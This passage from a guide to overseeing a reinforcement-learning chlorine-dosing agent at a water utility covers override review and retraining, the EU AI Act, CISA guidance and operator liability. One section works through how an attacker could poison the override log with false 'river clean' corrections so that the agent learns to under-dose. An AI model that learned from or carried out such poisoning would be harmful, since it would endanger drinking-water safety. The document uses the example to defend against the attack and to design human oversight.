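| Override | What the follow-up finds | At fault | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator raises the dose after several cold nights | Residual would have been too low each time | Agent | Retrain |
| Operator raises the dose after a hand test | Analyser reads high | Sensor | Recalibrate, and correct or exclude the false readings |
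| Operator undoes an increase during a storm | Residual falls two hours later | Operator | Improve the display or training, and do not use the dose as an example |
| Operator switches the agent off before a football game | Load rises as expected | Nobody | Give the agent a calendar of events |

Only the overrides on cold nights warrant retraining the policy on the correction. If engineers trained the agent on all four overrides as examples of good control, it would learn to ignore storms.

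The mistaken override is still worth keeping as evidence of how the plant responds. *Data-Driven Open-Loop Simulation for Digital-Twin Operator Decision Support in Wastewater Treatment* warns that a model trained on ordinary plant records learns associations that may not be causal. Suppose operators dose 1.8 mg/L of chlorine when the river is clean and the water consumes 0.8 mg/L, and 2.2 mg/L in storms, when it consumes 1.4 mg/L. The residual is 1.0 mg/L on clean days and 0.8 mg/L in storms, so a model trained only on dose and residual would predict that adding chlorine lowers the residual. An override in steady conditions, when only the dose changes, shows the true effect.

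Retraining should happen offline, on a copy of the agent, while the approved version keeps running. Luo and colleagues retrained their cooling agent every day on all the data up to that day. Daily retraining is reasonable where small violations are tolerable, but a water utility has far fewer corrections to add, and a bad one could do more harm. The utility can collect reviewed overrides and retrain every few months, or sooner if an override exposes a dangerous error.

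The new version must then handle the case that prompted the change and every earlier override in which the agent was at fault, because a fix for cold nights could worsen the dosing in spring. It also repeats the staged tests that the original agent passed. If it passes all of these tests, someone who neither made the override nor works for the vendor approves it. The approval should list the version, the data it learned from and the test results, and the old version should stay ready in case the new one performs poorly.

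### Mistaken and malicious inputs

A safety filter can catch a mistyped dose, but it can't detect that an operator has marked the wrong neighbourhood. Erring towards caution usually does less harm than the opposite mistake. If B is clean, removing it from the three-node network causes a needless loss of 12 − 5 = 7. If B is contaminated but marked safe, the town drinks contaminated water. An operator should therefore be able to add a restriction alone and immediately, but lifting one should require a second person or a test result. However, removing too many nodes would leave the town without water.

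Someone with a stolen login, or a grudge, could also teach the agent to under-dose. Suppose 60 genuine overrides raise the agent's dose by 0.1 mg/L on average, and an attacker adds 20 that lower it by 0.3, each with the plausible reason "river clean". The average correction is

$$\frac{60 \times 0.1 - 20 \times 0.3}{80} = 0$$

so a quarter of the records cancels everything the agent could have learned from the others. None of the 20 need be large enough to raise an alarm. Q-learning would resist an attacker who merely switched the agent off whenever it dosed high, as long as it still had enough chances to try high doses. It has no defence against false readings, or against engineers who retrain it to imitate false corrections.

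The review after each override gives the utility time to catch this. Engineers can compare overrides by person and by shift, and accept a lower dose as an example only if a hand sample confirmed that the water was still safe. If a corrupted version still gets through, the fixed lower limit stops it from dosing below 1.7 mg/L, and the interlock closes the outlet valve if the residual falls too low. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partners in several countries, warns that attackers can manipulate an AI system's data and models to bypass safety measures. It recommends access control, auditing and encryption, and notes that collecting operational data in one place helps attackers plan more targeted attacks. An override log needs particular care because it lists the situations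 in which the agent fails and how long the operators took to notice.

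## Meeting legal and staffing requirements

CISA and its partners describe every step in their guidance as voluntary. Other documents are binding on the utility, but it is not always clear from the wording which ones. The Great Lakes – Upper Mississippi River Board uses "shall" and "must" in its standards for waterworks, but offers them as a guide that each state can adopt or adjust. Wisconsin does have binding rules on leaving a plant unattended. In Europe, the AI Act binds both the companies that supply AI systems and those that use them. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July.

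| Text | Force | Who has to do what |
|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin's code | Binding in the state | The utility provides alarms, standby operators and daily visits |
| The Board's standards | Binding where a state adopts them | The utility staffs a surface-water plant full-time or gets an automation plan approved |
| AI Act, staff knowledge | Binding since February 2025, softened in July 2026 | Vendor and utility help their staff understand the AI they work with |
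| AI Act, high-risk systems | Binding from 2 December 2027 | The vendor makes human oversight possible, and the utility assigns competent people to it |
| CISA's guidance | Voluntary | The utility limits AI control without a human in the loop |

### Certified operators and unattended plants

In the United States, each state certifies its own water operators. Under the Environmental Protection Agency's 1999 guidelines, states are to require certification for everyone who makes process-control decisions that affect public health. A certified operator must also be available on every shift.

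An agent makes dosing decisions but cannot hold an operator's certificate. The supervising operator is responsible for the output of a PID loop, which holds a target that an operator chose. That responsibility may not extend to the agent's doses, because the agent chooses the target itself. The utility should therefore ask the state to confirm in writing whose decision an automatic dose is.

In its policy on factory-built plants, the Great Lakes – Upper Mississippi River Board says full-time operators are necessary at surface-water sources unless the state has approved an automation plan. It also requires full manual override, however automated the plant is. Its policy on unattended plants, which provides for automatic shutdowns and a standby operator, gives no number for a "reasonable response time", so the utility has to justify one. At the example plant, the operator can arrive 45 minutes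 after the alert with 20 minutes to spare, so someone who lived 65 minutes away would have no margin.

Wisconsin is more specific about alarms, which must cover flooding, intrusion, power failure, failure of a chemical feeder, and a chemical feed above or below its desired range. The last of these needs care when an agent sets the dose. If the "desired range" follows the agent's own request, the alarm checks only whether the pump delivered the requested dose. In the case of the analyser that read high, the pump delivered the 1.5 mg/L that the agent requested, so such an alarm would not have sounded. An alarm with a fixed lower limit of 1.7 mg/L would have sounded.

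The plant's operations manual must describe how operators respond to each alarm and name the first and second person to call. It must also cover challenge tests, in which staff create an alarm condition to see whether the system reacts. The utility must complete a six-month demonstration before the state approves unattended operation of a surface-water plant.

A six-month demonstration is long enough to reveal a faulty phone link or an unanswered alarm, but much too short to prove that the agent is safe. Six months without a dangerous error would rule out only error rates above about 6 a year. A demonstration from July to December would also miss the spring melt. If the state approved the plant before the utility installed the agent, the demonstration tested a different control arrangement, and the utility should ask whether it must repeat the demonstration.

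### What the security agencies advise

Nine agencies from seven countries, including CISA and Australia's cyber agency, wrote joint guidance dated December 2025. They advise owners to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, both for safety and because the software may respond too slowly. They add that when AI directly influences control, a problem can grow before operators notice it.

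One recommendation for AI that actively changes control logic is to set intervention points, where a person steps in when prompted by a safety threshold, another sensor or a change in the plant's state. Owners should also define the thresholds at which the plant returns to control without AI. The log should record the AI's decisions under a separate identity, so that an investigator can distinguish them from an operator's. Staff should keep their manual skills and learn to check the AI against other evidence, including what they can see and hear.

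This advice is hard to reconcile with the agents at ENEOS and Drayton Valley, which run in the mode that the agencies want to limit. The ENEOS record shows that a closed-loop agent can work for years at a plant with operators and active interlocks. The agencies' worked example is a maintenance predictor that can only read plant data, so they give little detail on how to supervise an agent that adjusts a dose every few minutes.

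The two positions are compatible if a person approves the risky decisions instead of all of them. The example agent makes 144 decisions a day, and an operator who had to approve each one would soon stop reading them. The plant could instead treat increases and cuts differently:

- The agent may raise the chlorine dose up to its usual limit without asking. A rise of more than 0.4 mg/L calls the operator, but the agent does not wait for an answer.
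- The agent may cut the dose by at most 0.1 mg/L from its value at the last hand test. Any further cut waits for a new test and the operator's approval.

In the analyser case, the dose at the last test was 1.8 mg/L. The agent would have stopped lowering the dose at 1.7 mg/L until somebody tested the water. The disadvantage is that the plant wastes chlorine after a storm. If the last test found a dose of 2.4 mg/L, the agent has to stay at 2.3 mg/L or above until an operator tests again, even if the river has cleared.

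The agencies' caution is more justified at night, because an operator at home can approve a dose cut by phone but cannot test the water. The utility should use the fallback at night or let the agent only raise the dose, at least until the agent has a long record of daytime operation.

The agencies also prefer designs that send data out of the plant without allowing permanent access from outside. A closed-loop agent on a vendor's servers needs that access to send setpoints back. Running the agent on site removes most of this problem. If that is impossible, a gateway can accept a single number, check it against the limits and reject everything else.

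The agencies advise that the contract require the vendor to disclose any sign that its AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action, and let the operator control when the AI features are off. They also advise owners to ask whether the product works without a continuous connection to the vendor. They say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in plants. That would rule out letting a language-model supervisor make the final decision after a fault, however well it did in simulation.

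### Human oversight under the AI Act

The AI Act divides its duties between the provider, who develops the system or puts it on the market, and the deployer, who uses it. For a dosing agent, these are normally the vendor and the utility.

Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it runs, either by building in the means or by telling the deployer what to set up. The people overseeing it must be able to:

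- understand its limits and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much;
- interpret its output, and disregard or override it;
- stop it, with a button or similar procedure that leaves it in a safe state.

Under Article 26, the utility must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also follow the vendor's instructions, monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months.

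None of this settles how quickly an operator must respond or how many plants one person may cover. A water plant can reach a "safe state" only if the stop button also starts the fallback.

### When an optimising agent counts as a safety component

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including AI systems intended as safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The European Union's July amendment excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of optimisation, efficiency or automation, but the next paragraph brings back any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. A vendor's claim that its agent only saves chemicals is therefore not enough to exclude it.

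For the example plant, a reasonable first reading would be:

| Function | Safety component? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling pumps to save electricity, with separate reservoir limits | Probably not | A failure mainly costs money |
| Setting the coagulant dose | Unclear | A failure can let microbes through, but an independent interlock may stop the water |
| Setting the chlorine dose | Probably | The chlorine is there to prevent disease |
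| Learned monitor that warns of contamination | Probably | Its purpose is to detect danger |

Adding a learned monitor to make an optimising agent safer could bring the plant under the high-risk rules (last row). This may surprise a designer, since the monitor does not control any valves.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interprets "safety component" more narrowly. The component must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, and an assessor should consider whether a backup system could prevent the harm. Considering backups helps a utility only if its interlock does not use the same analyser as the agent.

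"Physical integrity" is an awkward test for drinking water, since contaminated water can make a town ill without damaging a pipe. The draft's examples don't settle whether a closed-loop dosing agent is a safety component either. The agent looks more like software that adjusts traffic lights in response to traffic, which is a safety component in the draft, than software that only analyses traffic flow, which is not. The water examples include software that predicts sewer overflows affecting drinking water as a safety component, but none covers chemical dosing.

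The European Commission states that human involvement cannot change the purpose of a system, so a vendor cannot avoid the high-risk label just by using an advisory mode that requires an operator's approval. Narrow procedural or preparatory tasks are exempt, but recommending a chlorine dose hardly fits that exemption. Splitting the product into modules does not avoid the label either if they work together for a high-risk purpose.

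The size of the utility may matter more. Under the draft, the Annex III entry covers only entities that their government has identified as critical under a 2022 directive on resilience. The same chlorine agent could therefore be high-risk in a city but outside the rules in a small town, even though badly treated water would be just as dangerous to drink there. A utility can still require compliance in its contract with the vendor, without disclosing whether it has been identified as critical.

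The European Commission published this draft for consultation in May 2026, two months before the amendment changed the definition that the draft interprets. Even a final version would not bind a court. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A cautious utility should treat a chlorine-dosing agent as high-risk now, because adding logs and a proper stop procedure later would cost more.

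Utilities should also be careful about repurposing products. If a utility connects an agent sold for saving energy to its chlorine pumps, the utility can become the provider, with all the duties that follow. The original vendor normally has to help with documents and technical access, but the amended Article 25 exempts it if it clearly specified that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system.

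### Dates after the amendment

The high-risk rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026. The amendment postponing them took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery.

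The delay is partly due to missing technical standards. A vendor that follows an officially published standard is presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers. By October 2026 only one was available, on quality management, so a vendor that advertises full compliance with the Act's standards cannot yet demonstrate it.

Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* also mentions a grace period for existing systems. Under Article 111 of the Act, a system already in use is exempt from most of the high-risk rules until its design changes significantly. It is unclear whether retraining a policy counts as such a change, so a utility that retrains its agent every few months should not rely on this exemption.

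### A stricter rule for reactors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long required a licensed operator to be at the controls whenever a power reactor is running. With narrow exceptions for training, only licensed operators may move those controls. Anyone who uses other equipment that can affect the reactor's power needs the knowledge and consent of the operator at the controls. An operator on call 45 minutes away would not come close to meeting this rule. (A 2025 presidential order told the Commission to revise its regulations, so a designer should check the current text.)

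The Commission's 2023 plan for AI sets out four levels of use. At the first two, software informs or assists a person's decision. At the third, the software decides and a person supervises. At the fourth, it decides and nobody intervenes. The example agent is at the third level by day. It is officially at the same level at night, but for the first 45 minutes of an emergency it is closer to the fourth.

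Water plants have some reason to be less strict, since a contact tank and a reservoir give people hours to respond that a reactor crew may not have. The principle of knowledge and consent would still work well there. At the start of each shift, the operator could check the agent's limits and any open faults, then either accept closed-loop mode or choose the fallback. This takes a few minutes and prevents the agent from running for weeks under settings that nobody on duty has seen.

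### Who answers for a bad dose

The utility generally answers to the regulator for the water it supplies, whichever software chose the dose, though it may be able to recover money from the vendor. Under new EU product liability rules, people injured by defective software placed on the market after 9 December 2026 can also claim directly from its maker. Responsibility within the utility is less clear. CISA and its partners insist that people remain responsible for safety, and advise owners to agree on roles with developers and vendors before an incident.

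All of this responsibility could end up with whoever was on shift. Elish (2019) calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas here a person absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the company behind it. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel showed that the system had signalled a relief valve to close, but the valve was stuck open. The operators received much of the blame, although they had no direct indication of the valve's position.

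The ammonia case at the example plant could end the same way. Suppose the ammonia reaches the plant at 2:00 a.m. The operator needs the alert by 2:30 to correct the fault in time, but the agent's own corrections delay it until 2:50. A report that the operator "failed to respond in time" would be accurate but unfair, because nobody alerted that late could have corrected the fault in time.

An investigation should therefore establish what the operator could have done before deciding who was at fault:

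| What happened | Could the operator have prevented it? | Who should answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Operator approved a cut although the display flagged the chlorine reading and there was time for a test | Yes | The operator, and whoever set the training and workload |
| Operator approved the same cut with no sign of a false reading | Hardly | Whoever let the agent, alarm and interlock share an analyser |
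| The alert came at 2:50 | No | Whoever approved the alarm settings |
| The alert came in time, but the operator was dealing with a fault at another plant | No | The manager who set the roster |

The table shows where a repair would help, though a court may divide liability differently. For the cases in the last three rows, disciplining the operator would not make the plant any safer.

Despite the criticism, naming an overseer can be useful, because a certified operator who can refuse to run an unsafe plant is a real check on a manager who wants the savings. But the operator needs enough information to recognise the problem, enough time to act, equipment that works from where they are, and authority to stop the supply without asking anyone. If any of these is missing, the utility should not name that person as the safeguard. Holding operators personally responsible also gives them good reason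 to leave the agent off, since they could lose their certificates over its mistakes.

### Documents an assessor should ask for

- **Approval for unattended operation**, with its conditions and date, to show whether the regulator knew about the agent.
- **The operations plan.** The Imperial County Public Health Department expects it to list every operator's name, grade, certificate number and telephone numbers. The on-call roster and travel times belong with it.
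- **The event list and risk calculation**, including a diagram that traces every alarm and interlock to its sensor.
- **The vendor's statement of purpose**, with its reasons for treating the agent as high-risk or not.
- **The limits and the version history**, showing who approved each change to the policy.
- **Test records** for the interlocks, watchdog and fallback, including failed tests.
- **Drill records**, with the times of unannounced night drills.
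- **The contract**, especially the clauses on fault disclosure, updates and the operator's right to switch the agent off.

The assessor should also pick a recent night at random and ask for its complete log, including the doses the agent requested, the doses applied, the alarms and the name of the person on call. If the utility needs a week to produce the log, the on-call operator probably could not have seen that information that night.
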